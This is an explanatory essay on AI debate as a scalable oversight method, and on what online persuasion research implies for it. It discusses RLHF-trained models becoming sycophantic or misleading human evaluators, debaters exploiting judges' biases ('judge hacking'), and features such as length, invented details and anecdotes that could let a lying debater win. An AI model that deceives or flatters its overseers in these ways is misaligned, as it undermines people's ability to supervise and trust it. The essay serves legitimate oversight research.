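# What research on online argument implies for debate as a method of AI oversight

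## What is AI debate, and why does it depend on how people judge arguments?

AI debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which aims to let people or weaker AI models supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate among the techniques worth studying but cautions that it might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

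A judge in a debate sees arguments and has to infer the truth from them. The method works only if true answers tend to win arguments, which depends on what persuades people. Researchers have been measuring this for years, often on online forums and without AI in mind.

### Why human approval is a weak check

In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, a researcher who has run debate experiments, gave the example of an AI system that writes a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, and so cannot give feedback that would improve the next report.

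The standard way of training a chatbot on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This process doesn't measure truth directly. Accuracy raises the score when the people comparing responses can spot errors, but otherwise the score depends on how correct a response looks.

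Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this happens for one such feature, agreement with a user's false belief. In their idealised model, training reweights the probability of each response in proportion to e^(βr), where r is the response's learned reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. If responses that endorse the user's mistake earn a higher average reward than responses that correct it, even light training makes endorsement more common. Optimisation therefore amplifies a bias that was already present in the preferences people supplied.

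Something close to this happened in a product used by millions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later it began to withdraw the update (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). According to OpenAI, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which weakened the main one.

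The best-known experiment on the subject is weaker than its reputation suggests. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to check answers a model gave before and after training. Approval rose while correctness barely moved, and people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story on the reading task. The model being trained saw so little of it that roughly 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they repaired one of the reading experiments and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not rerun the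 human part, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, though it is a fair picture of what training produces when neither the model nor its evaluator has the information needed to tell which answers are correct.

### How the debate game works

Irving and his co-authors wanted a training signal that would hold up when the judge could not check an answer alone. Their game has five steps:

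1. Both AI systems, or agents, receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each agent trains to raise its own chance of winning.

In their example, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who heard only these answers would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. Neither agent has to list all the merits of Alaska and Bali. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii,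 she would have conceded the point and should lose.

A single line of argument can represent all the others because each agent had an incentive to choose a better line if it knew of one. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice who cannot judge a champion's move can still count the score at the end of a game between two champions. They also draw an analogy with complexity theory, in which a judge of modest ability can settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone, provided the debaters play perfectly.

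The judge's decision is also the training reward. The agents improve by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, and after training the system can answer questions without a debate. To reduce the human time needed, the proposal also allows for a model that learns to predict human verdicts and does most of the judging. Such a model would also learn the judges' systematic mistakes.

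The debaters' rewards depend only on the verdict. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a formal analysis of debate, defines a debate's error as the distance between its outcome and the true answer. Designers want that distance to be small, but neither debater is rewarded for reducing it.

In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may agree, but experimenters usually assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one. They reason that if an honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy and training ought to find it. The 2018 paper contains one experiment of this kind, on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, and the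 liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest agent won on 88.9 percent of the images. When the liar didn't have to commit, that fell to 74.4 percent. The result supports the logic of the game but is little evidence about persuasion, because the agents could only reveal real pixels, and the classifier had no opinions they could flatter.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To find out whether the opponent in a debate helps, researchers need to compare debate with a version that has no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called consultancy. The judge sees two possible answers and talks to a single expert, who argues for the right one or the wrong one depending on a coin flip. The judge can ask questions and decides when to stop. In this study, the expert could write twice as much per turn as a debater,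 so that judges in both conditions read the same amount of argument per round.

Researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person relies on one adviser who may be misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure. But a consultant argues for a falsehood half the time by design, while a real assistant may be right far more often. If debate beats consultancy, that shows an opponent helps when the adviser is as likely to be wrong as right. Experimenters use a separate baseline to test whether debate also beats a judge who answers unaided.

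### The premise, and who it is about

Irving and his co-authors rest the whole proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. The answer depends partly on the judge, because a refutation counts only if the judge recognises it as one. Two judges can read the same lie and the same rebuttal and reach opposite verdicts.

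The 2018 paper describes two ways this could go wrong. First, people are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's correct reply may rest on premises that both agents accept and the judge does not. Second, training a system to be as convincing as possible looks very much like training it to deceive. The paper's answer is that the opponent will expose the deception, and Michael gave the same answer in 2024 when an audience member raised the point. But this answer assumes the premise of debate. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues asked whether that premise would hold beyond questions with easily checked facts, and whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception. Researchers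 now call it judge hacking when a debater wins in this way, by exploiting the judge's predictable errors.

### Testing the judges without the machines

In 2018 no AI system could argue seriously in English. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge, so that researchers could study the human half of the problem as ordinary social science without waiting for better AI. Each experiment would test whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is an honest one. They stressed "winning" because debaters picked at random may be poor liars, and honest debaters could beat them but lose to more practised liars.

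They expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. If a judge drops a bias once somebody points it out, debate would help them reach better answers than they would alone. But if the judge likes to hear the bias confirmed, the debaters would learn to confirm it. If so, there may be a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm, though they called this an intuition and were unsure which side people fall on.

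Much of the programme concerns how well people judge debates without training, whether a test can identify good judges, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether groups judge better than individuals. Irving and Askell hoped to find "superjudges", similar to the amateur forecasters who predict world events better than professionals. They also wrote that in a useful test, the experimenters must know the right answer but the judge must not, and the false answer must be plausible. The judge also needs some facts to check, so a debate about a coin flip that the judge will never see would not be useful.

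Their own pilots were informal. In one debate on theoretical computer science, the layperson who sat in on the argument picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never corrected the mistake because the debater could not tell what the judge was thinking. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge, including several who only read the transcript, chose the honest side. A few debates among colleagues don't settle anything, but in the first one the true answer lost for a reason unrelated to the evidence. This work continues at the UK AI Security Institute. *AI alignment is a human problem*, written there by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving, lists biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

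### A simple model of a verdict

A small piece of arithmetic helps to separate the things that can decide a debate. It is an illustration, and nobody has established that judges' minds work this way. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A judge who gives the true answer a 50 percent chance has log-odds of zero, positive values favour the true answer, and adding on this scale is the same as multiplying the odds. In the model,

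**final log-odds for the true answer = prior belief + truth advantage + skill difference**

Prior belief is the judge's log-odds before hearing any argument. Truth advantage is how much more persuasive the case for the true answer is than the case for the false one when equally skilled advocates make them. Skill difference is the rhetorical skill of the advocate for the true answer minus that of the advocate for the false one.

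Suppose a judge starts out giving the true answer a 40 percent chance, or odds of 2 to 3. Suppose also that the evidence doubles those odds, and that polished rhetoric triples the odds in favour of whichever side uses it. If both advocates are polished, their rhetoric cancels out, the odds end at 4 to 3, and the judge narrowly picks the truth. If only the liar is polished, the same evidence leaves the odds at 4 to 9, and the judge picks the false answer.

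| Case | Prior belief | Truth advantage | Skill difference | Final log-odds | Judge's confidence in the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally skilled advocates | −0.405 | +0.693 | 0 | +0.288 | 57% |
| More skilled liar | −0.405 | +0.693 | −1.099 | −0.811 | 31% |
| Equal skill, judge starts at 10% | −2.197 | +0.693 | 0 | −1.504 | 18% |

In the last case nobody out-argues anybody. The evidence moves the judge in the right direction and the verdict is still wrong.

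Experimenters have handled the first term, the judge's prior belief, in different ways. Michael and colleagues used questions about obscure science fiction stories that the judges had not read. As a result, judges began 91 percent of debates with between 45 and 55 percent confidence in an answer, which put the term close to zero. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded each judge's belief beforehand and arranged for about half to start out wrong. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, analysed human verdicts with a similar equation, which adds a baseline leaning to the effect of rhetoric. That effect changes sign when the other side uses the rhetoric.

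Real judges may not simply add the terms. A judge with a strong prior belief may start further from the evidence and also discount it, which would shrink the second term. Proponents of debate hope the second term grows as both sides improve, because a better opponent finds more of the flaws in a lie.

The third term, the skill difference, looks like the easiest to control, since self-play pits a model against its own copy, but the same model may not argue equally well for true and false answers. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to stick to an assigned line of reasoning, because models fine-tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position. Reluctance to argue for a false answer tilts the skill difference towards the truth in an experiment, but training that rewards only winning would reward the model for overcoming that reluctance.

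## What do online forums record about persuasion, and how close is that to judging an AI debate?

Research on online argument mainly uses forums where users mark when they change their minds, debating sites where readers vote, and studies in which paid workers compare arguments. The standards for winning differ across these sources, but none of the standards requires the winner to be right.

### Deltas on ChangeMyView

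On ChangeMyView, a Reddit community, a user (the original poster) states an opinion and invites others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster answers it with a delta (the character Δ) and explains what changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard.

*ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) lists the forum's rules. Posters must hold the view themselves and be open to changing it. They must explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters and be ready to start answering replies within three hours. Challengers must dispute at least one aspect of the view, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. They may not be rude or accuse anyone of being unwilling to change. Users who acknowledge or hint that their view has changed "in some way" should award a delta. This is a low bar, since a poster who still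 supports the death penalty but now doubts that it deters murder should award one.

Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, collected 20,626 discussions from the forum's first two and a half years, and many later studies reuse their data. They counted only deltas from original posters, although other users can award them too. Although the forum is for people who want their views challenged, about 70 percent of discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the original poster ended without a delta.

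To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each winning line of argument with a losing one under the same post, choosing the loser whose opening reply shared the most vocabulary with the winner's. This gave them 3,456 pairs to analyse and another 807 for testing their predictions. Both arguments in a pair were addressed to the same person and roughly similar in content, so differences in style are easier to see.

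*Attentive Interaction Model* (Jo, Poddar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a discussion that suggests what a delta rewards. The poster thought DNA tests were worthless, partly because one had reported that the poster's mother was a quarter black when none of her parents or grandparents were. One challenger earned a delta by explaining how the genetic markers in such tests can mutate and concluding that the tests have limits but are not worthless. Another addressed the mother's result directly, arguing that genes combine so randomly that her known ancestry did not rule it out, but received no delta. After reading a sample of discussions, Jo and colleagues concluded that correcting a poster's minor points often has little effect, "regardless of the validity of the points."

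A missing delta is also weaker evidence than a delta, because someone may be persuaded and never comment again, as Dutta, Das and Chakraborty (2019) point out in *Changing Views*.

### Votes on debate.org

On debate.org, which has since closed, two users took opposite sides of a claim such as "Preschool is a waste of time". Each posted one argument per round, for up to five rounds, and any member of the site could then vote. Voters gave their stance on the claim before and after the debate. They also chose which debater behaved better, had better spelling and grammar, used more reliable sources and made more convincing arguments, with a tie allowed on each. Durmus and Cardie (2019) collected 67,315 of these debates and 198,759 votes for *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*.

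The votes allow two definitions of the winner. The site added up points and gave the most for convincing arguments. Researchers can instead count how many voters each debater won over. These definitions can produce different winners, because a voter may think one side argued better and still disagree with it. Durmus and Cardie found that the rating for convincing arguments correlated with both outcomes more strongly than the other ratings did.

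Debates in their collection average only three votes each. *GRASP* (2026), which uses a slightly larger copy of the data, drops 64,509 of 78,376 debates for having fewer than five votes and ends with 6,967. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) leaves out ties and debates decided by a single vote, which reduces 77,655 debates to 2,606. The remaining debates are mostly lopsided, and those are presumably easier to predict than close ones.

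Individual voters also often disagree. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) selected 833 political debates after excluding 199 that were only abuse, were in the wrong category or had no clear proposition. A single voter matched the majority on who argued better 61 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random choice among the two sides and a tie. If judges of AI debates vary this much, one judge's verdict is a noisy training reward.

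Live debates offer a cleaner measure of changed opinion. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) covers 108 debates that Intelligence Squared staged in the United States between 2006 and 2015. The audience voted before and after, and the side that gained more support won. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favour gained 20 percentage points and the side against gained 5. Scoring by gain removes the advantage of starting out popular, but a side can win even if most of the audience still rejects it. If one side rises from 20 to 35 percent and the other from 50 to 60, the first wins. A judge in an AI debate has to name the right answer, so the judge's prior belief still counts towards the verdict.

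### Crowd workers comparing two arguments

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, studied arguments outside of conversation. They made 16,927 pairs of short arguments from two debate sites, with both arguments in a pair taking the same side of the same question. Five paid workers, from a pool of about 3,900, judged each pair. They chose the more convincing argument or called the two equal, and wrote a sentence explaining why.

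The design was meant to keep workers' own opinions out of their judgments. Nobody had to choose between a case for atheism and a case for Christianity, and the instructions told workers not to judge whether the proposition was true. Two thirds of workers reported no view on the topic.

Their choices were fairly consistent. If argument A beat B and B beat C, then A usually beat C. For each topic, Habernal and Gurevych set aside ties and the least reliable labels, which left about 400 pairs, and they had to drop only 35 of those to remove every contradiction. So convincingness behaves roughly like a single scale, at least when all the arguments support the same conclusion. Judges in a debate compare arguments for opposing conclusions, and Habernal and Gurevych did not test whether a single scale also fits those comparisons.

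### What makes an argument good?

A worker's choice of the more convincing argument doesn't show whether that argument is well reasoned or merely sounds good. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) draws on theories going back to Aristotle to build a taxonomy of argument quality. It has three main dimensions, eleven narrower ones such as clarity and emotional appeal, and one for overall quality. Three raters scored 304 short arguments from Habernal and Gurevych's collection on every dimension, from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

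| Dimension | When an argument scores high | Agreement between the two closest raters (α) | Arguments on which all three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Its premises are worth believing, bear on the conclusion and together give enough reason to accept it | 0.44 | 40% |
| Effectiveness | It persuades the audience, or strengthens the agreement of people already on its side | 0.45 | 42% |
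| Reasonableness | It helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, and answers the objections one would expect | 0.50 | 41% |
| Overall quality | The rater's own weighing of everything above | 0.51 | 44% |

Krippendorff's α is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. These values are moderate, even though the conditions favoured agreement. The raters were experts and, as *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) notes, all three had co-written the taxonomy paper. In a pilot with seven of its co-authors and simpler guidelines, α never rose above 0.22. Wachsmuth and colleagues also report that at least two of the three raters gave the same score on more than 90 percent of arguments for each main dimension, but three people picking at random from three scores would do so 78 percent of the time.

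None of the dimensions measures truth. A sound argument in formal logic needs true premises, but Wachsmuth and colleagues follow a tradition that requires only acceptable ones, which the audience would be rational to believe, because the truth is often unclear. A cogent argument can therefore have a false conclusion. If a debater invents a plausible detail that the judge has good reason to believe and cannot check, the argument may meet every criterion for cogency.

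Arguments can also persuade without being cogent. One of Habernal and Gurevych's pairs was about compulsory physical education in schools. The first argument, badly misspelt, said that "112,000 people have died in the year 2011 so far" because of a lack of physical activity. The second said that some children, especially the rich children of rich parents, understand nothing else. Four of the five workers preferred the first, because they liked its statistics and its concern for health or disliked the harshness of the second. The fifth called them equal because neither cited any evidence.

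The winner is weak on cogency as the taxonomy defines it. Its number has no source, and nothing in the argument shows that inactivity caused the deaths or that school lessons would have prevented them. It was still effective with this audience. The opposing argument was feeble, but a debate judge also compares two arguments, so a bad one wins whenever the judge likes the other less.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. The experts' scores for cogency and effectiveness correlate at 0.81, but this does not show that well-reasoned arguments persuade, which would help the case for debate. The raters estimated effectiveness from the text and did not watch anyone change their mind. The same person also scored both dimensions for each argument, so a good impression on one could easily have raised the other.

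The crowd data do not settle the question either. Wachsmuth and colleagues say that the workers' choices in Habernal and Gurevych's study reflect effectiveness. Yet a companion paper, *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), compared 736 of those choices with the expert scores. The choices matched cogency and effectiveness equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for each, and overall quality slightly better, at 0.64. The paper concludes that some of the dimensions are hard to separate in practice.

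For the same paper, ten lay workers scored each argument on the full taxonomy. Their average scores agreed with the experts' at 0.43 for overall quality, but only 0.27 for cogency and 0.13 for effectiveness. A method that gives reliable workers more weight raised the last two to 0.38 and 0.31. Splitting the ten workers into two groups of five gave very different results. On cogency, one group's average agreed with the experts at 0.38 and the other's at 0.05. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) describes another project, whose workers said whether they would recommend an argument to a friend for use in a speech. Agreement there was only 0.12 on a similar scale, and the ratings tracked effectiveness more closely than any other dimension.

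If lay judges cannot reliably tell cogency from effectiveness, a debater who improves only the second may get credit for both.

### How far the forum findings carry over

The settings differ in who decides and in what they decide.

| Setting | Who decides | What counts as a win | Does an opponent reply? | Recorded right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | The poster whose view is under attack | Any acknowledged change of view | Only the poster | No |
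| debate.org | Readers who choose to vote | More points, or more voters won over | Yes | No |
| Intelligence Squared | A live audience | The larger gain in support | Yes | No |
| Crowd comparisons | Paid workers | The more convincing of two arguments for the same side | No | No |
| Typical AI debate experiment | A judge whom the researchers recruit or a weaker model | The judge picks the debater's answer | Yes | Yes |

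The last column matters most. In the simple model of a verdict, prior belief, truth advantage and skill add up to a result, and a forum records only the result. Researchers who run debate experiments can record more. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked participants to rate whether the official answer was really correct, how good the evidence was for each side, and how well each debater had used it. Unlike a delta, those ratings begin to separate the strength of the case from the skill of the debater.

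Forum data don't include a right answer, so they can make truth seem more or less persuasive than it is. If well-sourced arguments win, a reader may conclude that truth wins, which is too optimistic if liars can find sources as well. Concluding that truth matters little because style predicts success may be too pessimistic, since the winning arguments might also have been more accurate in ways that nobody measured. The crowd comparisons tend to understate the role of truth because the workers were told to ignore whether the proposition was true, while a debate judge is told to decide exactly that.

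On ChangeMyView, the person who posts a view also decides whether a reply has changed it. Posters have just defended their view in public and have to admit in public if they were wrong, so they are probably more stubborn than a judge with nothing at stake. But they also know their own reasons, and often the subject, while a debate judge by design knows less than the debaters. In that respect, results from the forum may underestimate how easily a judge can be misled.

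Some evidence suggests that the parties to an argument and its onlookers respond to different things. Musi and colleagues studied concessions, in which a writer grants a point before disagreeing. On ChangeMyView, concessions were about equally common in winning and losing comments. On Yahoo News, they were more common in comments that crowd workers had marked as persuasive. The comparison is loose, because the workers could apply that label to a comment that merely tried to persuade. Still, a technique may impress readers without persuading the person it addresses. The judge of an AI debate is an onlooker, so the votes on debate.org and at Intelligence Squared are a closer guide than deltas. Reddit's karma scores, which Dutta and colleagues use alongside deltas, also come from other readers.

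ChangeMyView is closer to consultancy than to debate. A challenger argues for one position and the poster questions it, but usually no skilled third person points out the challenger's mistakes. Rhetoric that earns a delta might fail against a competent opponent, so forum results could overstate how well it would work in a debate. Challengers have also read at least 500 characters of the poster's reasoning, so they can tailor their case to it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), one prompt for the AI debaters included instructions to look for flaws in the opposing argument and cite sources, but no information about the judge. Forum results would overstate the role of tailoring in a set-up like that. They may be a better guide to debaters that have learned a judge's habits through long training.

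Self-selection makes forum users look more open-minded than people in general. Tan and colleagues call ChangeMyView a model site for seeing whether opinions can shift "under favorable conditions", and people who are certain of a view have little reason to post it there. Judges in experiments have also agreed to listen, so they may be nearly as open-minded as forum users. An official who already has firm opinions about the question an AI system is answering is likely to be less open-minded.

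Many forum topics mix facts with values. Evidence can show whether executions deter murder but cannot alone settle whether the state should carry them out. Jo and colleagues found that deltas were most frequent on topics such as food, clothing and computer games, and even in discussions of food most posters gave one in fewer than a tenth of their replies. On debate.org, voters' political and religious beliefs predicted their verdicts better than the debaters' language did. These results probably understate how much evidence can sway people on a purely factual question. But people will also want AI systems to answer mixed questions, such as whether a policy report gives good advice, and for those the forums may be a more realistic guide than a quiz with an answer key.

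Most of the findings are correlations, and Tan and colleagues say they make no causal claims. They compare pairs of replies to the same poster on roughly the same topic, but the people replying may differ in knowledge or care. If winning replies contain more links, the links may persuade, or people who look for sources may also reason better. In the second case, adding links to a poor argument would help less than the correlation suggests.

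Training could shift the error in the opposite direction. Forum users mostly write as they normally would, whereas a model trained over thousands of debates to win could find ways to persuade that hardly appear in the forum data.

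## Which arguments win online, and would the same features help a liar?

Forums don't record which side was right, so they can't show directly whether true arguments win. They do show which features winning arguments share. If a feature is harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one, judges who respond to it will tend to favour the truth. If it is equally hard to produce for both, a liar can use it just as well.

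### What winning replies on ChangeMyView have in common

The fullest list of features comes from Tan and colleagues, who studied both the course of discussions and the wording of replies. In discussions that drew at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. The pattern also held among people taking part in the forum for the first time, which suggests that experienced users seeing new posts sooner is not the only reason for it. Order of entry is a weak guide to any single case. A program that used only this feature to choose between a winning and a losing argument was right 54.3 percent of the time.

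Some back-and-forth with the poster is correlated with success, up to a point. Challengers who wrote five replies in an exchange with the poster succeeded about once in 3,000 cases, and none succeeded in the 129 exchanges with six or more replies. Posters who are convinced early have little reason to go on arguing, so the long exchanges are mostly with posters who were never going to change their minds. The low success rate therefore doesn't mean that long debates persuade less than short ones.

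Posts that attract more challengers are more likely to end in a delta, though each extra challenger adds less. The gain seems to come more from the variety of arguments than from the number of challengers. Among threads of two to four replies that grew from one opening argument, those with a single challenger ended in a delta more often than those with several.

Tan and colleagues reproduce a discussion that illustrates their comparison of wording. The poster thought drivers should be free to choose their own speed as long as they weren't reckless. One challenger listed three problems, including who decides what counts as reckless and how courts would settle who caused an accident. Another won the delta with a longer reply that described what it is like to come up behind a car doing 40 miles per hour on a highway where everyone else is doing 65. Both objections are reasonable and neither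 rests on a disputed fact, so accuracy probably had little to do with the result.

Winning opening replies differed from losing ones in several ways across the 3,456 pairs. The winners were also longer, so Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison after cutting the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one.

| Winning opening replies had | After cutting both replies to equal length |
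|---|---|
| More words | No difference, by design |
| A smaller share of content words in common with the original post | Still true |
| More links, both in total and per word | Still true |
| Calmer words | Still true |
| A larger share of definite articles ("the" rather than "a") | Still true |
| More hedges, such as "it could be the case" | No longer significant |
| More positive words in total | Reversed |
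| More bullet points, bold type and italics | Not measurable |

Cutting a reply throws away much of its text, so an effect may disappear because it was false or because the text that showed it is gone. The features that show an effect even after the cut are better supported, but the others may still matter.

The best predictor of a winning reply was wording that differed from the original post. Winning replies shared fewer content words with the post but more of its small grammatical words, such as "the" and "of". Tan and colleagues suggest that new content words can signal new information or a new perspective on the question.

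On the 807 pairs held back for testing, a model that used only the overlap in wording between reply and post picked the winner 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model that used the reply's vocabulary was right 59.6 percent of the time, and one that used only its length did about as well. When the models could use everything the challenger wrote in the exchange, length alone reached 66 percent and overlap about 71 percent. Even the best of these models was wrong on more than a quarter of pairs. Luck or the poster's temperament could explain the errors. So could the substance of the arguments, including whether they were true, which the pairing was meant to make less of a factor and which nobody labeled.

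Predicting whether a poster would change their mind at all was even harder. Human annotators who compared two original posts did no better than chance at picking the one whose author later gave a delta. The best models had an AUC of 0.54, meaning that they ranked a random post whose author gave a delta above a random post whose author didn't 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

### What a feature costs a liar

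Suppose that 80 percent of honest advocates can produce a quotation that supports their case, but only 40 percent of liars can. A judge who sees such a quotation should double the odds that the advocate is honest. If 80 percent of liars could produce one too, the quotation should not change the judge's odds. In the simple model of a verdict, a feature adds to the truth advantage if it is harder to produce for a falsehood, and belongs to the skill difference if it is equally easy for both sides.

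A long, organised reply takes a person time and usually some knowledge of the subject, so forum users who are impressed by length may be responding to a weak but real sign of expertise. A language model can write a thousand fluent words for either side in seconds, so relying on length could mislead readers even if it worked tolerably well with human writers.

Whether these features help a liar also depends on whether anybody checks. Inventing a source is easy, and it hurts the debater only if the opponent or the judge looks it up and the judge then holds the invention against the debater.

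### Length, tone and stories

Length is the most consistent predictor of winning in this research. Luu, Tan and Smith (2019), in *Measuring Online Debaters' Persuasive Skill from Text over Time*, studied 4,486 contests on debate.org between people who had each completed at least five. Because most voters there sided with the debater they already agreed with, they counted a debater as the winner if more voters found that debater convincing despite having disagreed beforehand. Winners wrote significantly more than losers. On ChangeMyView, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, analysed 963,253 comments from the collection that Tan and colleagues had assembled. After they allowed for differences between individual commenters and between posters, the odds of a delta were still more than 40 percent higher for each standard deviation of length.

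These findings are all correlational. Longer replies may win because they contain more reasons, and a person with a strong case may have more to write. But a liar can always invent more material, while an honest advocate is limited to what is true, so length would also help a liar.

Calm wording and tidy formatting don't distinguish honest writers from liars either, since anyone can add them to a text without knowing the subject. An honest advocate might hedge because the evidence is uncertain, but a liar can copy the same phrases. On debate.org, hedging by itself did not separate winners from losers.

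Jargon is just as easy for an AI system to produce, but there is no clear evidence from the forums that it wins arguments. Winners' text on debate.org scored as slightly easier to read, though the score is based on the length of words and sentences, so it is only a rough measure of technical language. The evidence that apparent detail persuades is a little stronger. Tan and colleagues interpret the definite articles as a sign that specificity persuades, and winning replies also contained more phrases such as "for example". However, they found no difference in how concrete the words were. A liar can make up details like the unsourced death toll that won over crowd workers in the pair about school sports.

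Stories are another kind of detail. In one discussion that Nabhani and colleagues reproduce, the poster called "be yourself" useless advice. A commenter replied that they used to act like the person they thought their date wanted, until family, friends and finally a date told them to stop. The poster gave a delta and mentioned the example. Nobody on the forum could have checked whether the story was true.

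To measure the effect of stories at scale, Nabhani and colleagues had seven students label 620 posts and comments, then trained models on the labels and ran them over the whole collection. Comments that were one standard deviation more story-like had 57 percent higher odds of receiving a delta. There is roughly one delta for every 87 comments, so for a typical comment this would mean a chance of about 1.8 percent instead of 1.1. The strongest single feature was curiosity, defined as hinting at past events while leaving out details the reader would like to know. It was associated with 82 percent higher odds, compared with 16 percent for suspense.

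These estimates need some caution. The students agreed only moderately on what counts as a story, and two earlier analyses of the forum found weak or limited effects. When surprise was scored on a scale, more of it was associated with lower odds of a delta, but when it was scored as present or absent, its presence was associated with 51 percent higher odds. Nabhani and colleagues attribute this reversal to the information lost in a yes-or-no score, but it is still a reason not to rely on the figures for individual features. People who tell stories may also have relevant experience, which could be what persuades.

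If stories do persuade, they may be easier for a liar to supply, because a liar can invent the anecdote that suits the judge best, while an honest advocate can only use events that happened.

### Reputation and practice

Arguments win partly because of who makes them. *Influence via Ethos* covers more than a million debates over seven years on a platform where users mark successful persuasion. Good arguers collect reputation points, so simply comparing users would mix the effect of the points with the effect of arguing well. The study therefore controls for the text of the argument and uses differences in reputation that arose from how much competition a user had faced in earlier debates. If past competition affects a user's present success only through reputation, these differences isolate the effect of reputation. Ten additional points raised the chance of persuading someone by 31 percent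 of the platform's average rate. The effect varied with the content of the argument in a way consistent with readers relying on reputation when they have too much to process.

This is the only study here designed to identify a cause, and the cause it identifies, reputation, doesn't favor true claims over false ones. Reputation takes a long time to build, but users earn points for persuading people, not for being right. Someone with many points can use that reputation to support a false claim as easily as a true one. Experimenters can remove this influence from an AI debate by using two copies of the same model and hiding any record of past wins.

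Skill is harder to remove. Luu and colleagues measured it with Elo ratings, a system devised for chess in which

**probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))**

In the rating system Luu and colleagues used, the winner of each contest takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. A debater rated 1,900 has a 36 percent chance of beating one rated 2,000. The researchers forecast results from each debater's rating and the language of that debater's earlier contests, without looking at the contest in question. The forecasts were nearly as accurate as those of a model that used the language of the contest itself, and past language alone predicted at least as well as past results alone. So a good part of winning depends on the debater, whatever the topic or claim.

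They also argue that debaters improve with practice. They used each person's final rating to count upsets, meaning contests won by a debater with less than a 45 percent chance, and found fewer in the last fifth of people's careers than in the first. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a final rating depends most on recent results and so would fit late contests better than early ones even if nobody's skill had changed. Their finding that recent contests predicted the next result better than older ones is more convincing. Over time the best debaters also wrote longer turns and used more links and emotional words, but the ranking that identified them as the best was partly based on the same features.

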